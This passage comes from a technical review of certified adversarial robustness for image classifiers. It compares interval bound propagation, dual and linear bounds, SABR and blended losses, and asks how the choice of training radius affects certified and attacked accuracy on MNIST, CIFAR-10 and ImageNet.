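Morawiecki and colleagues reimplemented the method and found it fragile. When they raised the radius 2.5 times faster on MNIST, aiming for 0.4, the intervals inside the network never stabilized and training did not converge. With the original schedule on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the clean error of the large network soon fell to about 20%, but its certified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. Adding a penalty on the width of the intervals at every layer solved both problems.

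### The networks and the tests

Gowal and colleagues used networks with about 8,000, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden units. On MNIST, they trained a network of each size at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, once with IBP and once with adversarial training using seven PGD steps. They also trained ordinary networks for comparison.

The third defence was the certified training from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018), which extends the method Wong and Kolter used to train their MNIST network at 0.1. The bound comes from a linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity under linear limits. If a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the method replaces the bend in its graph with a straight-edged region. Every linear programme has a partner problem, its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid bound. The method therefore builds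 one dual solution by passing backwards through the network, instead of solving the programme.

This dual method takes far more computation than IBP. When done exactly, the computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Wong and colleagues made the growth linear by estimating the computationally heavy sums from a limited number of random vectors. Even so, one pass through MNIST with the small network took two minutes on a single graphics card, compared with 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training and 1.5 for ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues could not run the dual method on their large network.

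They attacked every network with 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points. For the proofs, they did not rely on the bounds used in training, because a network trained on one kind of bound often gets weak guarantees from another. The effect can be large. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small MNIST network with IBP and certified it at 0.3 in three ways. IBP left 10.68% of the digits without a guarantee. CROWN, a linear bound that is tighter than IBP on most networks, left 65.26%, and the dual bound left 97.77%.

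Gowal and colleagues therefore used an exact solver for all the defences. It treats each undecided ReLU as a switch that is either on or off, and searches the combinations for a perturbation that changes the label. They allowed ten minutes per digit. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a faster, looser linear bound, and if that also failed, they counted the digit as an error. The resulting error rates can therefore only be too high. The effect is small in the case they document, the small network trained with the dual method, where the solver ran out of time on 58 of 10,000 digits at a radius of 0.3.

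For the networks trained with IBP, the exact solver improved only slightly on IBP's own bounds. The table gives certified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and test radius | Certified error, IBP | Certified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
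| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

So training produced weights for which IBP, a crude bound, certified nearly as many images as an exhaustive search. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP's certified accuracy is about six percentage points lower.

The solver also found attacks that PGD had missed. For example, on the medium network trained with IBP at 0.1, all ten PGD runs at that radius failed to change the label of the 1,365th MNIST test digit, an eight, but the solver found a perturbation that makes the network classify it as a two. The successful perturbations lie in one corner of the cube. Over much of the cube, the gradient points away from that corner, and a search with large steps keeps bouncing between the edges without entering it.

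### Which training radius did best on MNIST

For each defence and test radius, Gowal and colleagues list the network with the lowest certified error, or the lowest error under attack where they had no certificate. The solver could not certify the adversarially trained networks within the time limit. The attacked error is 100% minus the attacked accuracy, and the true error lies between the last two columns.

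| Test radius | Defence | Best training radius | Clean error | Attacked error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Adversarial training | 0.2 | 0.59% | 1.34% | none |
| 0.1 | Dual method | 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% |
| 0.1 | IBP | 0.2 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| 0.2 | Adversarial training | 0.4 | 0.70% | 2.39% | none |
| 0.2 | Dual method | 0.2 | 3.22% | 6.93% | 7.27% |
| 0.2 | IBP | 0.4 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% |
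| 0.3 | Adversarial training | 0.4 | 0.70% | 3.73% | none |
| 0.3 | Dual method | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| 0.3 | IBP | 0.4 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| 0.4 | Adversarial training | 0.4 | 0.70% | 5.52% | none |
| 0.4 | IBP | 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% |

An ordinary network got 0.65% of clean digits wrong, 27.72% under attack at 0.1, and more than 99% at 0.2 and above.

At test radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, both IBP and adversarial training did best with a training radius larger than the test radius. This was not possible at a test radius of 0.4, which was also the largest training radius. The largest training radius was not always best, since training at 0.2 beat training at 0.4 when the test radius was 0.1.

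If distances gather just past the training radius, that would explain why it helps to train at a larger radius than the test radius. After training at 0.1, the distances of new digits would scatter around 0.1, and every digit that fell short would count as an error at a test radius of 0.1. Training at 0.2 would move most of the distances above 0.1. Zhang and colleagues, who include Gowal, found something similar in smaller networks. When they trained and tested at the same small radius on MNIST, IBP and their own method both overfitted to the training digits, and a larger training radius reduced the overfitting.

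The size of the benefit is less clear, because the table lists only the best-performing networks. Gowal and colleagues also chose these networks using the test digits, which makes their results look slightly better than they should. The rows are not independent either. IBP has a clean error of 1.66% at test radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so these three rows almost certainly describe one network. The same applies to the adversarial training rows that share a clean error of 0.70%.

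That makes it possible to read off part of an accuracy curve. The adversarially trained network loses about five points of attacked accuracy between radius 0 and its training radius of 0.4, ending at 94.48%. The IBP network's certified accuracy falls from 95.52% at 0.2 to 91.95% at 0.3 and 85.12% at 0.4. Both curves steepen towards the training radius, but neither collapses before it. (Whether every digit still looks like the same digit after a change of 0.4 is a separate matter.)

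Zhang and colleagues retrained the large IBP network with three settings of $\kappa$. Their best certified errors, computed with IBP alone, were within 0.3 percentage points of the original results at all four radii, so the MNIST results are easy to reproduce.

### Why the dual method did best at equal radii

A larger training radius did not help the dual method because it raised clean error too much. The network trained at a radius of 0.2 misclassified 3.22% of clean digits. Its certified error at a test radius of 0.1 must be at least that high, so it could not beat the network trained at 0.1, which had a certified error of 3.01%. Likewise, the network trained at 0.3 had a clean error of 13.52%, well above the 7.27% certified error of the network trained at 0.2. With IBP, raising the training radius from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced clean accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

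It is odd that the dual method should do so badly, since its bound is usually the tighter one. In the two-pixel example, it records how each hidden unit depends on each pixel, so the opposite effects of the second pixel mostly cancel. Up to a radius of 0.1 both units are sure to be positive and the bound is exact. Beyond 0.1, the input of the first unit may lie anywhere between $l = 0.2 - 2\varepsilon$ and $u = 0.2 + 2\varepsilon$, which includes negative values. The method then replaces this ReLU by a straight line through zero with the slope

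$$s = \frac{u}{u - l} = \frac{0.2 + 2\varepsilon}{4\varepsilon}.$$

The lower bound on the score becomes $0.2s + 0.2 - 2\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at a radius of about 0.178. The IBP bound reaches zero at 0.1, and the true minimum score reaches zero at 0.2.

To find the reason, Zhang and colleagues tracked the weights of a small MNIST network as they raised the training radius from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. Under the dual method, the second layer's weights did not grow, and they began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2, at about the same time as the certified error started to rise. With a training method that combines IBP and CROWN, the weights kept growing and the error rose much less.

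Shrinking the weights is an easy way to tighten the bounds, because smaller weights spread a perturbation less, but it also makes the network worse at telling digits apart. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the dual method pushes the network to shrink its weights in this way at large radii. They suggest that IBP avoids this because the calculation of interval bounds is itself an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth, with two opposite corners of the cube as input, and standard optimisers handle such networks well. Both explanations are conjectures based on a few training runs.

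At small radii, the dual method was competitive with IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Gowal and colleagues measured a certified error of 49.96% for the dual method and 49.98% for IBP, and Wong and colleagues had reported 46.11% with their own network.

### Test radii beyond the training radius

Every network trained at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 was also tested against attacks larger than its training radius, so the experiment could show whether adversarial training still protects there. Gowal and colleagues draw no conclusion about this in their text. They write that the training radius need not equal the test radius, and that "using higher values creates robust models that generalize better". They are recommending a training radius larger than the attacks a network must withstand. For this advice, they compare networks at test radii that their training covered.

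In the table of results, every winning network was trained at a radius at least as large as the test radius. At a test radius of 0.3, for example, a network adversarially trained at 0.4 beat all those trained at 0.1 and 0.2, but the table doesn't show by how much.

Only the plots of accuracy against test radius could show a fall, and they contain two kinds of line. For each network size, a bold line shows the best accuracy that any of the four training radii achieved at each test radius. This line would hide a sharp drop at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, because it switches to a network trained at a larger radius as soon as one network's accuracy drops. Even a fall as steep as the one Shaeiri and colleagues measured between 0.3 and 0.4 would not appear on a bold line if another network, trained at 0.4, scored 94% at that radius.

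The faded lines show each network separately, so a sudden loss of robustness would be visible on them. Gowal and colleagues give no numbers for these lines and do not discuss what happens to them past the training radius. They remark that the dual method gets worse quickly as the radius grows, but they attribute this to large training radii, so the remark is about how well the method trains networks, not how a trained network performs outside its training radius. For measured falls in the robustness of adversarially trained MNIST networks, we have to rely on figures from Shaeiri and colleagues and from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell.

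Two papers that build on this work also train at larger radii than they certify. Zhang and colleagues trained at 0.2 to certify MNIST at 0.1, and at 0.4 to certify it at 0.2 and 0.3, and gave overfitting as the reason. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) trains on PGD attacks over larger perturbations than it certifies. A third paper, by Morawiecki and colleagues, cites Gowal and colleagues for the interval bounds and the training schedule. None of the three treats Gowal and colleagues' work as evidence that adversarial training fails beyond its training radius.

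### Colour photographs

On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues tested each network only at the radius they had trained it for, so these results don't show how the networks perform at other radii.

| Test radius | Defence | Clean error | Attacked error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 15.54% | 42.01% | none |
| 2/255 | Dual method | 36.01% | 45.11% | 49.96% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
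| 8/255 | Adversarial training | 20.33% | 75.95% | none |
| 8/255 | Dual method | 71.03% | 78.14% | 79.21% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

Training for guarantees reduces accuracy much more here than on MNIST. At 8/255 the IBP network gets half of the clean photographs wrong and has a guarantee for about a third of all photographs. At 2/255 the certified error fell with network size, from 56.43% for the small network to 54.78% for the medium one and 49.98% for the large one. Gowal and colleagues think that IBP restricts how much of a network's capacity training can use. They found mostly zeros in the first-layer filters of their robust networks, much as Mądry and colleagues had on MNIST.

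IBP also beat adversarial training under attack at 8/255 by about ten points, but only for networks of these sizes. With a different network, Mądry and colleagues had reached an error of 52.96% under an attack of 20 PGD steps without restarts. The large IBP network had an error of 60.1% under the same attack.

The results table gives the training radii as 2/255 and 8/255, but Gowal and colleagues note in an appendix that for CIFAR-10 and SVHN they trained IBP at a radius 10% larger than the one they wanted to certify. The network tested at 8/255 was therefore trained at 8.8/255. This gave IBP a small safety margin on photographs too, though the experiment does not show whether it helped.

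Zhang and colleagues learned directly from Gowal and colleagues that the IBP certified error of 68.44% at 8/255 depended on an extra loss term taken from PGD adversarial training. Without that term, the error was 73.52% with IBP's own bounds and 72.91% with the solver, which is also the result in the first version of the paper. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the network without the term and with a slightly different schedule, their lowest certified error was 70.81%. Adversarial training may therefore have added two to five points to the published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

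On SVHN at a radius of 0.01, IBP and the dual method had nearly equal certified errors, 37.60% and 37.96%. The adversarially trained network had an error of 29.06% under attack and no certificate.

The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Gowal and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels. Their network had 1.8 million hidden units, too many for the exact solver, so the certificate comes from IBP alone. At a radius of 1/255, the IBP network had a clean error of 84.04%, an attacked error of 90.88% and a certified error of 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. It was guaranteed to label about 6% of the photographs correctly at that radius. An adversarially trained network labelled 30% correctly under attack, but with no guarantee for any of them.

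## Certified training after 2018 and the radius it trains on

Gowal and colleagues got their best certificates for MNIST at a radius of 0.3 by training at 0.4. Their method used the same radius for the region open to the attacker and the region whose bounds entered the loss. Later methods search for attacks over a cube at least as large as the test radius, but either compute bounds over a much smaller box or give the bounds little weight in the loss. Whether training beyond the test radius helps therefore depends on whether the larger radius applies to the attack or to the bounds, and on how large the test radius is.

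### Linear bounds early, intervals later

Zhang and colleagues combined two kinds of bound in CROWN-IBP. Each training step first passes intervals forward through the network, as IBP does. It then uses CROWN to work backwards from the class scores, replacing every ReLU whose input could be negative or positive with two straight lines, one below its graph and one above. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the cube is easy to find because each pixel goes to one end of its range.

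The lower line passes through zero, with a slope of 1 if the unit's interval reaches further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, with the picture (0.6, 0.4) and the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) - 0.3$, the input of the first unit lies between $0.2 - 2\varepsilon$ and $0.2 + 2\varepsilon$. The slope is therefore 1, the second pixel cancels out, and the bound is $0.4 - 2\varepsilon$, which is exact. It certifies every radius below 0.2, whereas IBP certifies radii only up to 0.1 and the dual method up to about 0.178.

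Full CROWN repeats the backward pass for every hidden layer. CROWN-IBP takes the ranges of the hidden units from the intervals and runs only the pass that starts at the class scores, which makes it fast enough for training. The loss then uses a mixture of the two lower bounds on the margin:

$$(1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues usually started $\beta$ at 1 and lowered it to 0 as the radius rose. The tighter linear bounds stabilise early training, when the interval bounds are very wide. Lowering $\beta$ then shifts training to the interval bounds before the linear bounds can over-regularise the network. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, they kept $\beta$ at 1 throughout and used the linear bounds for the certificate too. The table gives the best certified accuracy they reached with each method on the same network.

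| Dataset and test radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.53% | 92.98% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.20% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.81% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.19% | 33.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.88% | 23.20% |

CROWN-IBP lost its advantage at the larger radii in *CTBENCH*, which re-tuned both methods on a newer seven-layer network. It led IBP by about one point at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but trailed it at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%). The benchmark used a variant of CROWN-IBP that takes less computation and bounds the loss for all classes at once, which may account for some of the difference. But other work had also found that training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to optimise.

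### A box smaller than the test radius

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, kept the crude intervals and shrank the region. Their method, SABR, first runs PGD over the full cube of radius $\varepsilon$ to find a high-loss picture $x^*$. It then draws a small box around that picture and computes interval bounds for the box alone:

$$\tau = \lambda\varepsilon, \qquad x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^*,\; x-(\varepsilon-\tau),\; x+(\varepsilon-\tau)\big), \qquad L_{\text{SABR}} = \ell\big(\hat z(x',\tau),\,y\big).$$

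Here $\tau$ is the radius of the box and $\hat z(x',\tau)$ are the worst-case scores that IBP gives for it. The clipping moves the centre inwards just enough to keep the whole box inside the original cube. The method becomes adversarial training as $\lambda$ approaches 0, and it is IBP when $\lambda = 1$.

In the two-pixel example at a radius of 0.15, IBP counted a safe picture as misclassified. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the small box has a radius of 0.03. PGD lowers the first pixel to 0.45, clipping moves the box's centre to (0.48, 0.4), and the interval bound over the box is 0.04. The picture now counts as correct, so training doesn't distort the weights to fix a nonexistent error.

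On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255, which gives boxes of radius 0.2/255 and 5.6/255. At 2/255 they also multiplied the output interval of each undecided ReLU by 0.8. They compared the results with the best published IBP figures.

| Test radius | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | SABR, clean | SABR, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 79.24% | 62.84% |
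| 8/255 | 48.94% | 34.97% | 52.38% | 35.13% |

SABR improved certified accuracy by ten percentage points at the smaller radius but hardly at all at the larger one, where it needed a box nearly as large as the cube.

### Why the full region can still be certified

A certificate depends only on the finished network, so the training loss doesn't have to bound anything. Müller and colleagues certified the full cube after training with MN-BaB, a verifier that tracks far more detailed shapes than boxes. When its first bound is too loose, MN-BaB splits undecided ReLUs into on and off cases, much like the exact solver of 2018.

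The network still has to be safe over the whole cube and simple enough for the verifier to finish, and whether it is depends heavily on where the box is placed. With $\lambda = 0.05$ at 2/255, boxes around adversarial examples led to 61.0% certified accuracy on the first 1,000 test pictures. Boxes of the same size gave 27.4% when centred on the original pictures and 28.3% when placed randomly, although both had slightly higher clean accuracy. Training on a box at the point where the network is closest to failing pushes the network to widen its margin there, and the margin is mostly larger in the rest of the cube.

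The small box also keeps the number of undecided ReLUs low. Interval bounds over the full cube at 2/255 left 3.67% of ReLUs undecided in a SABR network, 1.18% in an IBP network and 65.5% in an adversarially trained one. The verifier therefore has few cases to split in the SABR network, but far too many in the adversarially trained one.

This approach relies on a strong verifier. For the SABR network in *CTBENCH*, interval bounds alone certified 12.12% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, CROWN-IBP bounds certified 44.79%, and MN-BaB certified 63.61%. For the IBP network, the same three methods certified 54.22%, 54.57% and 55.99%, so a stronger verifier made little difference.

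### Blending the attack loss with the certified loss

SABR is one of several ways to train between an attack and a certificate. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a family of losses expressive if a single setting $\alpha$ moves it continuously upwards from the attack loss, at $\alpha = 0$, to the certified loss, at $\alpha = 1$. SABR qualifies, with $\lambda$ as the setting. Their simplest example, MTL-IBP, just takes a weighted average:

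$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(z(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(\hat z(\varepsilon),y\big),$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked picture. Gowal and colleagues had also averaged two losses, but their other term was the loss on the unaltered picture. A second version, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss.

These simple averages matched or beat the more elaborate methods, and De Palma and colleagues concluded that the form of the loss matters less than being able to tune $\alpha$. They also found that the values of $\alpha$ that best approximated the worst-case loss did not always produce the best networks. This weakens Müller and colleagues' explanation that SABR works because its loss is closer to the true worst-case loss than either PGD's or IBP's, although it was closer on a small MNIST network.

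The best weight for the interval loss depends strongly on the radius. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP did best on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.01$ at 2/255 and $\alpha = 0.5$ at 8/255. A small amount of interval loss is enough to make a network certifiable at the smaller radius, but at the larger one it has to make up half of the total.

### Which training radius the re-tuned methods use

*CTBENCH* gave each method the same network, verifier and tuning effort, so its choices of training radius are the best guide to whether training beyond the test radius still helps. For MNIST with a test radius of 0.1, it trained every method at 0.2. For CIFAR-10 with a test radius of 2/255, it tried training radii of 2/255, 2.5/255 and 3/255. SABR and a related method, STAPS, did best at 3/255, while IBP, CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP did best at 2/255. However, MTL-IBP used 2/255 only for its interval bounds and computed its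 attack over 4/255.

At small radii, several of the leading methods still benefit from a larger search region, but the region they bound has become smaller. The re-tuned SABR, for example, searches for attacks up to 3/255 from the image and then bounds a box of radius 0.3/255.

For MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the benchmark trained only at the test radius. IBP trained at 0.3 certified 93.80% of MNIST digits at that radius, more than the 92.98% that Zhang and colleagues had reached with CROWN-IBP trained at 0.4. A larger training radius is therefore no longer necessary for a good result. It might still help, because the two networks also differ in architecture and initialisation. The benchmark also added a tuned penalty on large weights to control overfitting, but this explains little of the difference, since IBP reached 93.56% without it.

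### The best certificates by 2026

The two strongest recent methods add a teacher, a network that has gone through ordinary adversarial training. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), trains the certified network with CC-IBP while pulling the activations before its last layer towards the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, instead trains the certified network to give the same class probabilities on attacked pictures as the teacher gives on clean ones, and adds an IBP loss. The figures below are all for CIFAR-10, and those for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from *CTBENCH*.

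| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

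At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, nine points above re-tuned IBP. At 8/255, the certified accuracies of all the ReLU networks are within a point of one another, about as much as repeated runs of one method can differ. Eight years of work on training losses have raised clean accuracy at 8/255 but have barely raised the certified accuracy of equally tuned ReLU networks.

SortNet, a 2022 design that doesn't use ReLUs, has the best certified result at 8/255. Each of its class scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the l-infinity norm, so a prediction is certified at radius $\varepsilon$ if the top score exceeds every other score by more than $2\varepsilon$. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius.

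Certified accuracy has also improved on harder images. On ImageNet downscaled to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 14.12% at a radius of 1/255, compared with about 6% for Gowal and colleagues.

### Certificates away from the training radius

The main results of *CTBENCH*, De Palma, and Melis and colleagues give one certified accuracy for each network, at the radius it was meant for, so they can't show whether certified accuracy drops sharply beyond that radius.

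Zhang and colleagues' MNIST results do cover smaller radii. One CROWN-IBP network trained at 0.4 had 98.18% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 95.87% at 0.2, 92.98% at 0.3 and 87.41% at 0.4. Like the IBP network of 2018, it lost certified accuracy faster as the radius approached 0.4. Jung and Szyller certify a CROWN-IBP network trained at 8/255 on a grid of radii up to 16/255, and record the largest radius at which each CIFAR-10 picture is still certified.

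Such curves take almost no extra computation for networks with a known Lipschitz constant, because each picture's margin gives its safe radius directly. *LipNeXt* (2026) includes several for l2 perturbations of CIFAR-10. One older network, AOL, has 71.6% clean accuracy and certifies 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0% of pictures at three increasing radii, the largest being 108/255. Its accuracy declines steadily over that range. Another network, SLL, has a higher clean accuracy of 73.3% but certifies only 47.1% of pictures at the largest radius, so the two curves cross.

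### What certification costs in clean accuracy

The seven-layer network in *CTBENCH* reaches 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Melis and colleagues use the same architecture for teacher and student, so the loss of clean accuracy can be split into a part due to adversarial training and a part due to certification.

| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
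| Ordinary training | 91.27% | 91.27% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 88.67% | 73.55% |
| AD-CERT student | 79.21% | 53.69% |
| Points lost to adversarial training | 2.60 | 17.72 |
| Further points lost to certification | 9.46 | 19.86 |

The split at 8/255 is approximate. The best adversarially trained network in *CTBENCH* kept 78.95% clean accuracy at that radius, and certification lowers accuracy by about 25 points relative to that network. On MNIST, the AD-CERT networks for radii of 0.1 and 0.3 lose only 0.25 and 0.65 points compared with ordinary training.

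Adversarial training alone also loses far more at 8/255, so some of the widening is unrelated to proofs. The rest comes largely from how intervals grow. Most ReLUs in a trained network are off, and a narrow interval that lies entirely below zero is reduced to zero width at the ReLU. A wider interval crosses zero, and its positive part passes to the next layer. Müller and colleagues proved that, when the intervals' centres lie more often below zero than above it, the average width after a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the width before it. Several layers compound the effect. At a large radius, training must therefore constrain the weights much more to keep the bounds useful, which leaves the network less freedom to tell classes apart.

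Measurements in *CTBENCH* fit this account. At small radii, the methods that constrained the weights least had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii, that pattern did not hold, and every certified network was much more constrained. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified training also reduced the number of active units, while adversarial training did not.

A better verifier would recover little of the accuracy lost at 8/255. The AD-CERT student keeps 36.69% accuracy under attack at that radius, so its true robust accuracy is at most 0.85 points above its certified accuracy, compared with 3.31 points at 2/255. The training methods also tend to fail on the same images. Six methods in *CTBENCH* all failed to certify the same 5,206 of the 10,000 test images at 8/255. If their failures had been independent, only 766 images would have been left uncertified by all six.

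## CIFAR-10 classifiers trained at one radius and attacked at another

Most certified results on CIFAR-10 give one accuracy per network, at the radius it was built for. Attacking a network takes far less computation than proving its robustness, so testing many networks at many radii is practical. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) used plain adversarial training to train ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, at every multiple of 1/255 up to 12/255, and WideResNet-28-10, a larger network, at every second one of these radii. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at radii up to 12/255. The table gives some results for ResNet18.

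| Training radius | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.58% | 18.15% | 1.49% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2/255 | 88.79% | 77.85% | 56.39% | 35.31% | 19.37% | 9.63% | 4.28% |
| 4/255 | 88.09% | 79.08% | 65.46% | 50.31% | 36.20% | 24.41% | 15.48% |
| 8/255 | 84.63% | 76.69% | 68.50% | 58.60% | 48.77% | 39.64% | 31.17% |
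| 12/255 | 83.50% | 71.01% | 65.20% | 58.97% | 52.53% | 45.67% | 39.27% |

### A slope instead of a cliff

Each of these networks loses accuracy gradually just beyond its training radius. The one trained at 8/255 loses 9.8 percentage points between 6/255 and 8/255 and 9.1 between 8/255 and 10/255, so its accuracy falls at nearly the same rate on both sides of the training radius. Raising the attack radius by half, from 8/255 to 12/255, lowers its accuracy by 17.6 points. By contrast, an MNIST network trained at 0.3 lost 76 points when the radius rose by only a third.

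The nearest adversarial example that PGD finds is between 8/255 and 10/255 away for about 9% of the test photographs, and between 6/255 and 8/255 away for about 10%. The distances do not cluster just past the training radius.

Accuracy falls somewhat more sharply beyond the training radius for networks trained at small radii. The network trained at 2/255 loses 11 points of accuracy as the perturbation grows from zero to 2/255, and another 21.5 points between 2/255 and 4/255. It still labels 19% of the photographs correctly at 8/255, four times its training radius, where the ordinary network gets none right. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 therefore protects beyond the training radius, but much less than training at the larger radius would.

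### The best training radius is larger than the test radius

In each column of the table, the best network was usually trained at a larger radius than the attack. In the full set of ResNet18 results, the best training radius was 2/255 for attacks at 1/255, 4/255 for attacks at 2/255, 5/255 for attacks at 3/255, 8/255 for attacks at 4/255 and 9/255 for attacks at 5/255, or about 1.7 to 2 times the attack radius. For attacks at 8/255, ResNet18's accuracy was still rising at the largest training radius, 12/255, so the best radius may be larger still. WideResNet's accuracy against attacks at 8/255 peaked at 55.81% with training at 10/255, compared with 53.72% for training at 8/255 and 54.67% for training at 12/255.

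The exact position of each peak means little, because the curves are flat near the top. All the ResNet18 networks trained at 8/255 or more scored between 58.60% and 59.12% against attacks at 6/255. Training at 3/255 and at 4/255 gave results within 0.1 points of each other against attacks at 2/255.

Training far above the test radius can lower accuracy under attack. At 2/255, the ResNet18 trained at 12/255 scored eight points lower than the one trained at 4/255. Sridhar and colleagues found this surprising, since training at 12/255 allows every perturbation of size 2/255 and the networks differed little in clean accuracy. But allowing a perturbation in training doesn't ensure that the network learns to resist it on new photographs.

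Clean accuracy also doesn't show most of the damage. The network trained at 12/255 is only 1.1 points behind the one trained at 8/255 without an attack, but 5.7 points behind under an attack of size 2/255. The 12/255 network loses 12.5 points over the first 2/255 and only about 6 over each further 2/255, so it labels about one test photograph in eight correctly but with very little margin.

Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning", which means training networks at increasing radii until the error on validation images attacked at the expected radius starts to grow, then keeping the last network before that happens. This still requires guessing the attacker's radius, and it multiplies the amount of training.

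Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, had tried smaller increases with a tougher set of attacks. They trained WideResNet-28-10 at 1.1 and 1.2 times the test radius of 8/255, with and without 500,000 extra photographs. They also tested TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with the loss

$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big).$$

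The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's predicted probabilities from those for the clean image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

| Method and training radius | Attacked accuracy at 8/255 | With extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Adversarial training, 8.8/255 | 51.65% | 58.72% |
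| Adversarial training, 9.6/255 | 51.81% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES, 8.8/255 | 52.80% | 59.21% |
| TRADES, 9.6/255 | 52.50% | 58.64% |

Ordinary adversarial training gained one point from the larger radius without extra photographs and 0.4 points with them. Ten repeated runs at 8/255 had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point, so the 0.4-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance. The extra photographs added far more, 7.6 points. TRADES gained less than a point from the larger radius without the extra photographs and lost accuracy with them. Gowal, Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger radius mainly shifts the balance from clean accuracy towards robustness, which TRADES already controls through $\beta$.

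In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) improved robustness by training at twice the attack radius. They trained with a one-step attack, which is fast but tends to fail at large radii. To stabilise training, they saved the network's weights repeatedly during an initial run, extracted the 80 main directions in which the weights had moved, and trained again from the start along those directions only. Among training radii from 8/255 to 20/255, 16/255 gave the best accuracy against attacks at 8/255. Under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts, accuracy rose from 48.22% with training at 8/255 to 51.46% with training at 16/255, though the gain was smaller under a stronger set of attacks. Clean accuracy fell from 82.36% to 78.64%.

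### Small radii and common corruptions

The best training radius is even smaller when the test images are corrupted but not attacked. Sridhar and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions. ResNet18 had its highest average accuracy, 81.97%, when trained at 2/255. Its accuracy fell steadily as the training radius grew, to 75.46% at 8/255 and 69.37% at 12/255. WideResNet also did best when trained at 2/255.

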